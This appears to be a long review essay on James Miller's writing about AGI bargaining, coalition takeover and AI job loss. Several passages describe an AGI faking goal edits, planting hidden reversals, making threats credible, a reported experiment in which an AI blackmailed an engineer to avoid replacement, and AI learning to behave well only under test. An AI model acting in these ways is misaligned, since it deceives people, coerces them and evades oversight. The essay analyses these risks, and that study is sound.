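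A more ordinary case involves credible promises, which are ones the speaker will have an interest in keeping when the time comes. In the paper's game, a woman called Alice can play Nice or Mean, and the AGI promises to reward her for playing Nice. The paper gives no numbers, so these are invented. Playing Nice lowers Alice's payoff by 3 and raises the AGI's by 10. The reward lowers the AGI's payoff by 4 and raises Alice's by 5.

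| Outcome | AGI | Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays Mean | 0 | 0 |
| Alice plays Nice and gets no reward | 10 | −3 |
| Alice plays Nice and gets the reward | 6 | 2 |

Once Alice has played Nice, the AGI does better by keeping the reward. She can foresee this, so she plays Mean and both end with nothing.

Now suppose the AGI visibly rewrites its utility function so that breaking its word lowers its utility by 5. (Any penalty above 4 would work.) Cheating Alice would then leave it with 10 − 5 = 5, while rewarding her would leave it with 6. Alice can rely on the reward, so she plays Nice and ends with 2. The AGI ends with 6 and never incurs the penalty, so it also gains 6 under its old utility function.

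The same method makes threats credible, and Alice does badly as a result. Suppose the AGI can punish her for playing Mean, which would lower its own payoff by 2 and hers by 6. Ordinarily, it would have no reason to punish her after she played Mean. But if it faced a penalty above 2 for not carrying out its threats, it would punish her, so Alice plays Nice. The AGI ends with 10 and Alice with −3. With these payoffs, an AGI that can bind itself would rather threaten than promise.

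If Alice could rewrite her own mind, she could deter blackmail by making it unbearable to give in. The paper notes that it is hard to distinguish blackmail from hard bargaining. If two agents have to agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that can't bear to take less than $80 will probably get $80, but if both are like that, they will get nothing.

People and firms often keep promises to protect their reputations. Miller and colleagues thought reputation would work less well for an AGI that can rewrite itself, because it could cheat Alice, then install the penalty and win the next person's trust. Refusing to install the penalty would also look suspicious, just as a defendant would look guilty for refusing a harmless truth spell.

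An AGI would still not want to become honest about everything. Suppose it has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one and, if unsure, only raid the fields. An AGI that can't lie will say the castle is strong whenever it is, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If the castle is worth 100 and a raid does 10 in damage, an honest AGI loses 50 on average, while one known to lie loses 10. Bargaining may therefore produce machines that keep particular promises but deceive people about much else.

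### What Alice has to be able to see

The commitment is worthless unless Alice can check it. An AGI might show her its code, or let a program they both trust inspect the code and report only the utility function. Its past actions would also give her some evidence. But Alice knows that the AGI would do best by faking the change and collecting the full 10.

It could also actually change its utility function but hide a program that later restores the old one. The altered AGI wouldn't want to go back, so the authors expected it to use resources searching for traps its earlier self left. The resources used in the search, and Alice's fear that the search might fail, make the change less valuable.

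The skeptical referee also asked why anyone should trust a utility function that the AGI can edit again tomorrow. By the usual argument about protecting goals, an AGI that now hates breaking its word will judge any further edit by that standard and reject one that would let it cheat. This addresses open changes of mind, but not faked edits or hidden reversals, which are harder to detect the further the AGI's abilities exceed Alice's.

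The model therefore fits dealings between near equals much better than dealings between a superintelligence and people. The paper opens with a story in which a paperclip maximizer with roughly human-level intelligence gives weight to its programmers' wishes so that they won't turn it off. It considers just pretending to do so, but calculates that they would probably catch it. A more capable AGI might have calculated that it could avoid being caught, and chosen to pretend.

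Another referee raised updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows whatever policy it would have wanted to commit to in advance. Such an agent would pay Alice without changing its utility function, and the referee thought AGIs would probably rather reason this way than rewrite their goals. The authors chose not to pursue the matter. The objection seriously weakens their claim about goals, but it weakens their account of bargaining less, because Alice would still need to see that the AGI reasons this way.

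### One AGI, a few rivals, or a crowd

The paper's prediction depends on how powerful an AGI is relative to others. An AGI far more powerful than everyone else has no reason to change its goal, because it doesn't need anyone's trust. The weak orthogonality thesis therefore survives, since a lone superintelligence can go on wanting paperclips forever. A sudden intelligence explosion would create this situation, so the paper gives no reason to worry less about the catastrophe that Miller feared in *Singularity Rising*.

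An AGI with a few powerful rivals will probably make some changes to its utility function. A more intelligent AGI will understand game theory better and so choose different changes, which makes its goals depend partly on its intelligence. Miller and his coauthors use this to argue against the strong orthogonality thesis. The argument seems right, but the strong thesis is easy to refute, since a single environment in which agents destroy anything that wants paperclips would be enough. Arguments about AI risk mostly need the weak version. The preprint's title, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, claimed a violation of the thesis as a whole. A referee worried that readers would cite this against AI risk, and Miller and his coauthors narrowed the title and added a disclaimer to the abstract.

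The prediction is more drastic under intense competition. In this scenario, many AGIs need the same resources and have the same technology, any that falls slightly behind dies, and they can't agree to compete less. Each devotes a fraction *p* of its utility function to influencing other agents, for example by being a reliable ally, and the rest to its original goal. If a higher *p* brings in more resources, every AGI has to keep raising it, so *p* approaches one.

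One author, presumably Miller, teaches the idea with a story on the first day of his game theory course. Lord Voldemort offers to free 70 percent of a starving city from the need to eat, choosing those who have mutilated themselves most. People keep cutting themselves to be chosen, until survival is hardly better than death. The AGIs would give up their goals for the same reason.

The paper suggests that the surviving AGIs might all end up with the same utility function, in which case it seems they could cooperate and call off the race. Miller and his coauthors replied that this depends on what the AGIs want. AGIs that all want more paperclips can work together, but AGIs that each want their own survival remain rivals, however alike they are. There may also be no single best utility function. If aggressive AGIs beat passive ones but ruin each other, a mixture of the two will persist.

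Alliances preserve more of the original goals. A referee pointed out that when a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer each give half weight to the other's product, the total concern for paperclips doesn't fall. The referee concluded that each AGI is in effect a seat at the bargaining table, so if the one people build maximizes only paperclips, human interests will go unrepresented.

Miller published three related papers in these years. "An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences" (2019), with Yampolskiy, concerns an AGI that can't trust its future self to carry out its present plans. "When two existential risks are better than one" (2019) argues that evidence for two dangers can be more reassuring than evidence for one, if the dangers tend to rule each other out. "Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety" (2020), with Yampolskiy, Häggström and Stuart Armstrong,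 proposes giving players advice from chess programs, some of which are secretly designed to make the players lose, as practice for dealing with AI advisers that people can't fully check.

### Hanson on coalitions of AIs

Robin Hanson gave a more hopeful account of a world with many AGIs on Miller's podcast, *Future Strategist*, in an episode dated 30 April 2023. He and Miller assumed that none of the AGIs would share human values. Miller's summary of the argument on LessWrong uses the example of a group of people who agree to kill everyone over 80 and share out their property. They might promise to do it only once, but nobody could rely on the promise. Members would fear becoming victims themselves, just as leaders of the French Revolution were later executed. They would be safer respecting property, and the argument holds that the same is true of AGIs tempted to rob humanity.

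Suppose, using invented numbers, that robbing people would make each AGI 1 percent richer but create a 3 percent chance that its partners later take everything it has. On average it would end up about 2 percent poorer, so it should leave people alone.

Miller replied that AGIs might coordinate much better than people do. Members of a coalition could rewrite their code so that, after the robbery, none of them would ever want to attack another. This is the same commitment as in the game with Alice, but many players make it at once. If it cut the risk of betrayal from 3 percent to half a percent, the robbery would be worthwhile. People couldn't join because they can't rewrite themselves. They also need the Earth kept in a condition that may not suit machines.

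Miller concluded that a great deal depends on interpretability, the ability to understand how an AI works inside. Ideally, people would master it before any AGI could take over. The worst case may be that AGIs master it and people never do, because AGIs could then verify one another's commitments while people could not. Miller suggested that if people can't build AGIs they understand, perhaps they should build ones that are extremely hard to understand, even for the AGIs themselves. These might prevent anyone from creating more readable AGIs, which would have an advantage in forming coalitions.

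When Miller repeated the suggestion in a later post, a reader objected that if people can't build a readable superintelligence, they surely can't build one that is provably unreadable to other superintelligences. The person who replied, apparently Miller, granted that this might be right. Another problem is that researchers won't know interpretability has failed until very late, and making AIs deliberately obscure before then would throw away their best chance of checking them.

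Guive Assadi has since developed a position close to Hanson's in *The case for AI property rights*. Assadi adds that when expropriation becomes normal, people stop working and investing, so even those who keep their property find little to buy. Robbers lose a lot this way if their victims produce much of what they want, but AGIs would lose little if they did nearly all the work and robbed only humans.

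Filan (2026), in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, discussed two hard cases with Assadi: sudden improvements in the ability to coordinate, which is Miller's worry, and the British settlers in Tasmania. The settlers took the Tasmanians' land while still respecting one another's property, without having to rewrite their minds. Age is a poor boundary between robbers and victims because the robbers expect to be 80 one day. The settlers didn't expect to become Tasmanians, just as AGIs will not expect to become human. On this view Miller's reply to Hanson was too modest, because a clear boundary between robbers and victims might be enough without any special code. Hanson's argument is stronger if AGIs see people as merely the weakest property owners, because any AGI may one day be weaker than newer ones.

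### Pleading with a superintelligence

On 18 March 2023, six weeks before the podcast, Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and Alexander F. Miller (2023) argued for mercy in *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, a letter to a future AI. They hoped the AI would read it before becoming powerful. They assumed that it would neither love nor hate people, and they drew heavily on an earlier message of this kind by Alexey Turchin.

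Some of the letter's arguments are economic. Keeping people alive would take a superintelligence very few resources, while killing them would be hard to undo if they later proved useful. Other AGIs might hesitate to trade with an AI that had robbed its creators. The remaining arguments are stranger. The AI might be in a simulation that tests its intentions, its builders might have hidden a trap in its code, or aliens who value biological life might be watching.

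These stranger arguments weigh a tiny sacrifice against a small chance of an enormous loss. If sparing humanity takes a billionth of the AI's resources, even a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything is an expected loss a thousand times larger. The 2020 paper had discussed this kind of reasoning under the name "Pascal's mugging", in which someone gains by making a threat so huge that it works even though it is almost certainly empty. The paper suggested that an AGI might alter its utility function to become immune to such threats. An AI that did so would ignore much of the letter. It could also imagine equally unlikely beings who would punish it for sparing people.

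The letter drew 73 comments. The best one answered in the role of the AI, which agreed to keep people around while it was unsure whether they were useful, since this took few resources. But it warned that it would soon work out the best strategy, so its uncertainty would not protect people for long. This refutes the argument about keeping options open. The commenter also asked why other unfriendly AIs should trust it any less for killing humans, a question the exchange with Hanson left open.

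Another reader feared that an AI persuaded by the letter might keep people alive in conditions that made their lives not worth living. Some thought the authors should plead with the people building AI, and others thought an AI might take some of the arguments as threats. One commenter defended the letter, accepting that nobody could argue with a finished superintelligence but seeing a small chance that such texts would influence its values during training. Chakrabarti (2025), in *Epistle to the Successor*, revised the letter to make its arguments less centered on human interests.

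### King Lear and the markets

Miller (2023) explained his reasons for fear more fully in *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us*, an entry for a contest run by the charity Open Philanthropy, posted on 23 May 2023. He compared people to King Lear, who divided his kingdom according to how well his daughters professed their love. Two of them knew what he wanted to hear and didn't care about him. Lear could not safely test how they would behave once they had power over him, because testing this would have meant giving them that power.

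Miller then imagined two AIs competing for people's trust. One cares equally about people and paperclips and never lies, while the other wants people dead and lies freely. The liar can win by truthfully pointing out that its rival has admitted to caring about something besides people. People are in Alice's position and cannot see the code, and the safer AI's honesty about its mixed motives counts against it.

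Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Miller on Twitter that taking control requires a desire to lead, which many of the cleverest scientists lack, and that AI assistants wouldn't have it unless people built it in. Miller thought an AI wouldn't need this desire, because power helps with almost any goal. His later essay *AI Is Going To Kill Us All—or Save Me* cites an experiment in which Anthropic gave an AI the role of assistant at a fictional company. The AI read emails showing that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often tried to blackmail him. This is some evidence against LeCun's view, although the researchers had arranged a scenario in which blackmail was an obvious way to avoid being replaced.

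Miller put most of his hope in the possibility that unaligned superintelligences would find it useful to keep people alive. Besides the argument about property, he thought they might want markets for the information that prices provide. A price summarizes a lot of information about what a resource is worth elsewhere, which is more useful to agents with more complicated plans. This is a good reason to expect markets among superintelligences, but the case for including people in them is weak because, as Miller acknowledged, AIs could run markets without humanity. He also acknowledged that even if humans survived, they would probably lose most of the universe's resources.

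He returned to conquest and markets in two short LessWrong posts in January 2024, "Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors" and "Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers". The later post also uses Cortés, to make a point about values. Miller wrote that if the Spanish had shared the Aztecs' religion and accepted their king as the rightful ruler, the two sides would naturally have cooperated and Spanish weapons would have strengthened the empire.

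### How likely Miller thinks catastrophe is

In the May 2023 paper, Miller "cautiously" put humanity's chance of survival at between 10 and 40 percent. He expected the race to build superintelligence to continue. His estimate was loose. For one small part of it, he assumed a 10 percent chance that aliens are nearby, a 50 percent chance that they would stop a deadly AI and a 50 percent chance that they would do so without wiping people out, and concluded that aliens alone give humanity at least a 2.5 percent chance of survival.

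His main reasons for hope apply only if there are several superintelligences, so the estimate should depend heavily on whether one gets far ahead. If, for illustration, people had a 5 percent chance of surviving a single dominant AI and a 45 percent chance of surviving several rivals, Miller's range would correspond to a chance of rivals anywhere from one in eight to seven in eight, which leaves his old disagreement with Hanson almost entirely open.

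Khan (2024) interviewed Miller for the podcast *Unsupervised Learning*, in an episode released on 23 February 2024. In the episode notes, *James Miller*, Khan reports a 10 percent probability that people will become immortal, as Ray Kurzweil predicts, and a 90 percent probability that AI will push humanity aside as it consumes the available resources. This split matches the pessimistic end of the 2023 range, but it is probably rough, since it excludes the possibility that people survive and remain mortal. Miller expected AI to pass human intelligence by about 2030 and nearly godlike AI to appear around 2050, with 10 to 20 very good years for the economy first.

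In the later essay, Miller calls himself an "AI doomer" but gives no percentage. He writes that creating an AI much smarter than people without first learning to align it with human values would probably lead to extinction or something worse. This claim is narrower than the one he made to Khan, because it leaves open how likely people are to solve alignment in time.

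## Job loss and historical precedents for catastrophe, 2026

Miller's papers on bargaining assume that superintelligences already exist. His March 2026 essay "No Humans Need Apply" covers the years before that, and argues that AI will destroy most jobs and that comparative advantage will not save them. He had first written about robots and jobs in a 2003 column, where he argued that people would always find something worth making.

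LessWrong automatically rejected the essay because Miller had written it with help from AI. He had also used AI to help write an essay on historical precedents, which the forum published in January. In his appeal, Miller repeated the rejected essay's line that an inability to use AI productively "would undermine either my argument or my claim to expertise". He planned to change the title and try again, and soon afterwards he posted "Past Automation Replaced Jobs. AI Will Replace Workers.", which is very likely the same essay.

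### Why Miller expects most jobs to go

Miller thinks the Luddites were right to fear stocking frames, which destroyed skilled textile work. But cheaper clothes and higher output also created work for mechanics, haulers and clerks. People who left farms went into factories, and later generations went into offices. Each move depended on people having abilities that machines lacked. AI can learn the new jobs as well as the old ones, so Miller thinks it is becoming harder for displaced workers to move into new kinds of work.

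He starts with software because cheaper software makes other work cheaper to automate. Suppose an office spends five hours a week on a routine report, at $30 an hour, and a program that could produce it would last three years. The program would save about $23,000, so the office won't pay a developer $50,000 for it. If a manager can get an AI to write the program for $1,000, the office will automate the report. Firms have many tasks like this, too small or too unusual to justify a software project. AI also helps build the next generation of coding tools, and an improved tool can reach millions of users in a single update.

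The first jobs to go are those that a firm can assign, complete and check on a computer, such as customer support, bookkeeping and routine legal drafting. Recent graduates are the most exposed because juniors do the most standardized work in a profession. A firm can cut junior jobs without dismissing anyone by leaving empty posts unfilled. Firms used to train beginners because they would need experienced people later. A firm that expects AI to do the senior work by then has less reason to do so, and students have less reason to train, as Miller had argued in 2023. But if AI improves more slowly than expected, firms will run short of experienced staff, and the few people who did train will be very well paid.

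Employment figures may look healthy during this period. A firm that adopts a new model usually adds it to the existing procedure and has staff check the output, which saves little labor. The big savings come when the firm redesigns the procedure. Miller thinks most firms haven't done this yet, so he considers a solid job market weak evidence that jobs are safe. This is reasonable, but it also lets him discount the most obvious evidence against his forecast. A fairer test would look only at firms that have finished redesigning their work. If they sell much more and keep as many staff as before, slow redesign isn't what has kept job losses low.

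Robots will take physical jobs later than software takes office jobs because kitchens, building sites and sick patients are less predictable than files, and mistakes can injure people. Miller takes driverless cars on public roads as a sign that these obstacles won't protect physical jobs for long. He expects employers to rebuild workplaces around machines that need no breaks, after which keeping the remaining human workers will seem unusual and expensive.

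Governments could require firms to employ people, but Miller thinks this would protect few jobs. Foreign customers won't pay extra for a car to preserve American employment, and a household whose robot can fix a leak won't wait for a licensed plumber. A country that enforced such rules widely would become poorer and militarily weaker than its rivals. That is an argument against protecting most jobs, but a country growing rich from AI could easily afford to keep human judges and nurses.

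Miller expects firms to still have customers if wages disappear, because the owners of machines will have profits to spend, and governments can buy goods themselves or tax the profits and give people money. He doesn't object to a life without work, and once wrote of "honorable unemployment." He worries that people whose labor is worthless will depend entirely on whoever controls the machines, whether human rulers or the AI itself.

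### Doughnuts and gravity controllers

The essay replies to the 2003 column with an example in which robots have taken over Antarctica. The robots can make a doughnut in one second and a gravity controller in sixty. People need sixty seconds to make a doughnut and can't make gravity controllers at all. If people trade a hundred doughnuts for a controller, the robots spend sixty seconds making it and save the hundred seconds they would have spent on the doughnuts, so they gain forty seconds. People spend a hundred minutes baking and get something they could never have made, so both sides gain however far ahead the robots are.

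The wage ceiling in the wine and cake example also applies here, though Miller doesn't calculate it. A person takes an hour to make the sixty doughnuts that a robot makes in a minute. If robot time costs $1 an hour, an hour of human baking is worth at most about 1.7 cents. At the price in Miller's example, the person earns 1 cent for that hour.

This is less terrible than it sounds, because 1.7 cents also buys sixty doughnuts. People who own a kitchen and can get flour are no poorer than before the robots came, since they can still bake for themselves. Miller next argues that they are in trouble if they lose the kitchen, because the trade works only while people control what they need for production. If someone else owns the land, the factory or the energy supply, that owner will use whichever workforce earns the most from it. Comparative advantage, Miller writes, "may preserve trade without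 preserving wages". A robot makes 3,600 doughnuts an hour in a kitchen where a person makes sixty, so when kitchens are scarce, people will be unable to match the rent that robots' owners can pay.

The economics blogger Noah Smith is more hopeful in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, which he wrote in 2024 and reposted in 2026. Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at everything. But he argues that AI needs computing power, which is always limited, and that computing power used for one job isn't available for another. In his example, an hour's medical appointment produces $1,000 of value if AI does it and $200 if a human doctor does. The same computing power would produce $2,000 in electrical engineering, so its owner will use it for engineering and leave the appointment to the human.

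Miller and Smith agree about the logic of trade but disagree about the price of machine time. At $1 an hour the baker's ceiling is 1.7 cents, but at $3,000 an hour it would be $50. Smith expects the price to stay high because a richer society will want more of AI's most valuable work, and he claims that no amount of physical abundance would change this. That claim is too strong, because if computing that earns $2,000 costs only $500 to supply, investors will keep adding more until it earns little more than $500. At that price the AI doctor offers $1,000 of value for $500, and the human doctor, who offers $200 of value, couldn't compete even by working for free. Smith therefore has to assume that computing will remain expensive to produce, as well as limited at any one time. His reason for expecting this is that the cost of building a chip factory has tended to double every four years.

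Econlib published a similar defense of human work in May 2026, conceding that cheap computing would lower the floor under wages. It argued that chips are near their physical limits, with only a 140-fold improvement in density left before a transistor gate is one atom wide. But 140 is a ratio of lengths, and the number of transistors that fit on a flat chip rises with the square of that ratio, which would leave room for an improvement of about 20,000-fold.

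In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which AI can do all work and computing power grows without limit. In his model, the wage for any skill can be no higher than the cost of the computing needed to replace it. Wages stay above zero and are higher on average than before AGI, but labor's share of national income falls towards zero because computing keeps growing and the supply of people doesn't. Comparative advantage can't reserve any essential kind of work for people, because a growing economy needs more of each kind than a fixed number of people can supply.

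Restrepo also cites estimates that help show how long computing might stay scarce. All the world's computers together perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. By these estimates, the computers equal 1,000 to 100,000 brains, and their capacity would have to double 16 to 23 times to equal 8.2 billion brains. If it doubles every year, Smith could be right for about two decades. But an AI bookkeeper needs much less computing than a whole brain, so Miller's ceiling could apply to some jobs very soon.

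The change may also be uneven. Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo's view that wages adjust gradually if a shortage of computing power limits AI. If the limit is instead a lack of better algorithms, he thinks each breakthrough can suddenly cut the pay of people whose tasks it covers, while workers whose tasks AI can't yet do temporarily earn a premium.

Miller and Smith nearly agree about horses. Miller notes that breeders kept producing better horses and engines still replaced them. Smith adds that horses remained useful for pulling things, but the city land and human effort they required had become more valuable elsewhere. AI's owners could similarly bid up the price of energy until people can't afford it. In *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, Smith notes that data centers already use more than 7 percent of American electricity, and he suggests sharing the income from AI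 or reserving some natural resources for people. On both accounts, people's standard of living eventually depends more on their property and legal claims than on their abilities.

### Evidence from 2026

AI's ability to do computer work has grown very quickly. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent at the time. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

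These scores don't translate directly into lost jobs, because someone has to check the AI's work. Suppose checking a project takes a fifth as long as doing it, and a client gives every project to the AI first and has a person redo the failures. At a success rate of 2.5 percent, work that used to take 100 human hours would take 117.5, so the client wouldn't use the AI. At 41.3 percent, it would take about 79 hours. The AI saves no labor until its success rate passes 20 percent, and every further improvement saves more. This supports Miller's claim that employment can look normal for a long time while AI is improving fast.

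Evidence from programming is less favorable to Miller. According to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. AI-generated code can automate the rest of the economy only if it becomes software that people use, and most of the extra activity apparently didn't. Miller did expect the difficulty to shift from writing code to deciding what should exist and judging whether it works. But as long as people make those decisions, the shift creates work for them. The figures may also miss some of the software he had in mind, since a tool that a manager builds for one office may never be counted as a release.

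Hiring data fit the essay best. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied American payroll records for millions of workers up to June 2026. They found no sign that AI was displacing workers across the economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The November 2025 version had put the gap for young workers at 16 percent and located it mostly in occupations where AI replaces work rather than assisting with it. Employers had adjusted more by employing fewer young people than by paying them less, whereas Miller expected them to hold down pay as well.

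Miller deserves only limited credit for this as a forecast. The Stanford team first published its findings in August 2025, seven months before his essay, so only the later widening of the gap tests his prediction. The cause is also uncertain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results early descriptive indicators rather than causal estimates. The Korean article *신입 채용 감소, AI 때문인가 경기 때문인가* (Lee, 2026) cites a New York Fed analysis showing that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall before ChatGPT came out. It also reports a Bank of Korea finding that South Korea lost 285,000 youth jobs between June 2022 and June 2026, 94 percent of them in industries highly exposed to AI. Those industries gained 173,000 jobs for people in their fifties.

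Hiring could decline before AI is doing the work. In a LessWrong comment, Miller suggested that businesses might look ahead and not hire for new jobs, because training takes time and firing is costly. If so, hiring should fall most in jobs exposed to AI that have long training periods, whereas if AI is already doing the work, hiring should fall most where current models perform best, however short the training. Comparing the two groups of jobs would help show which explanation is right.

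### Thirteen precedents

The January essay, *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, which also appeared in the journal *SuperIntelligence*, is about survival rather than jobs. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so people can easily dismiss warnings about one as fantasy. Miller responds by describing thirteen ways a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe and matching each with cases where something similar has already done serious harm.

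| Risk | One of Miller's precedents |
|---|---|
| A more capable party takes control | Pizarro's conquest of the Inca Empire |
| Very different goals all lead to seeking power | Revolutionaries who first seize the army and the press |
| Hired power turns on its employer | The Mamluks in Egypt |
| A system pursues a flawed measure of success | Soviet factories that met quotas by weight with huge, useless nails |
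| Events move too fast for human control | Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes of automated trading |
| A system rewrites people's values | Fungi that control the behavior of ants |
| Competition punishes caution | Doping in sport |
| Production causes suffering on a vast scale | Rubber extraction in the Congo Free State |
| Bystanders bear the risk | Leaded gasoline |
| Leaders knowingly choose disaster | The mobilizations of July 1914 |
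| Oversight selects for deception | Volkswagen's emissions software |
| A system becomes too central to switch off | The protocol that directs internet traffic |
| Goals drift away from the founders' intentions | Harvard, founded to train Puritan ministers |

A ruler who relies on hired power risks employing a force too strong for any other to restrain. Egypt's Ayyubid sultans bought boys from the steppe, cut them off from their families and trained them as cavalry with no base of support outside the court. When Sultan al-Salih Ayyub died during a war, these Mamluk officers controlled the main army, the forts and the treasury, and within a few years they ruled Egypt. Miller infers that people who hand critical systems to an AI may be unable to take them back, regardless of the contract's terms.

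The comparison is good because the sultans, like today's AI companies, tried to shape their servants' loyalties from the start. Miller's other example, the Ottoman Janissaries, is a little more encouraging. They served the court well for generations but became dangerous as they gained wealth and connections in the capital, and Sultan Mahmud II finally destroyed the corps in 1826. This suggests that training for loyalty can work for a long time, and that employers should be careful about what they let the force accumulate.

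Oversight can select for deception because evaluators reward whatever passes their tests. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognized an official emissions test and reduced the car's emissions only while the test lasted. Miller infers that an AI trained under human review may likewise learn to behave well only when it detects a test. His cuckoo example is a closer analogy, because Volkswagen's engineers meant to cheat, while the worry about AI is that training could produce cheating nobody intended. Host birds throw out eggs that look wrong, so the cuckoo eggs that survive are the ones that look right, without any bird planning it. The Volkswagen case is more useful for showing how cheating can be caught, since researchers exposed it by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads.

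A system can also become impossible to remove even if it doesn't resist removal. The Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet, dates from 1989, and its designers assumed that its users could be trusted. One mistake can divert or block a whole country's traffic. Engineers know this, but switching the protocol off would stop the internet, so they add partial repairs. Miller also cites OpenAI's attempt to withdraw its GPT-4o model, which it brought back after users protested. He infers that operators might keep a dangerous AI running because stopping it would be too disruptive. This is the most convincing of the three inferences because it requires no superhuman ability or hidden goals. It is also the furthest from showing that AI could cause extinction, since the internet has so far survived its faulty protocol.

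Miller chose his cases because harm occurred, so they show that each pattern is possible but not how often it happens. He gives ten examples of hired power turning on an employer, but his list doesn't show how many times people hired such forces. If they had done so only twelve times, the next employer should expect disaster, but if they had done so a thousand times, the rate of disaster would be 1 percent.

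That is enough to answer someone who thinks these dangers belong to science fiction. But Miller begins nearly every section by stating that superintelligence poses a "significant risk of catastrophe", and judging whether a risk is significant also requires looking at cases that ended well. Miller agreed in a comment that the essay "would have been stronger if it included successful defenses". Very few of the precedents came close to causing extinction. The main exception is the Great Oxygenation Event, when bacteria began to release oxygen, which was poisonous to most life at the time.

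In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) tried to estimate the probability of catastrophe from historical reference classes, or groups of comparable cases. The share of cases in a group that ended badly is a first estimate of the probability that the new case will too. Freitas-Groff knew of no earlier attempt to do this for superhuman AGI, largely because nothing like it has existed.

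This method counts the harmless cases, but the estimate depends heavily on which group of cases is used. If AGI is like the arrival of human intelligence, the group has one case, which went badly for many other species, whereas if it is like a corporation, there are millions of cases and none has ended humanity. Miller's essay could help researchers choose a group because it describes the mechanism behind each danger. For example, to estimate the risk from hired power, a researcher could count every hired force that was stronger than its employer's own guards, including those that served out their contracts and left.
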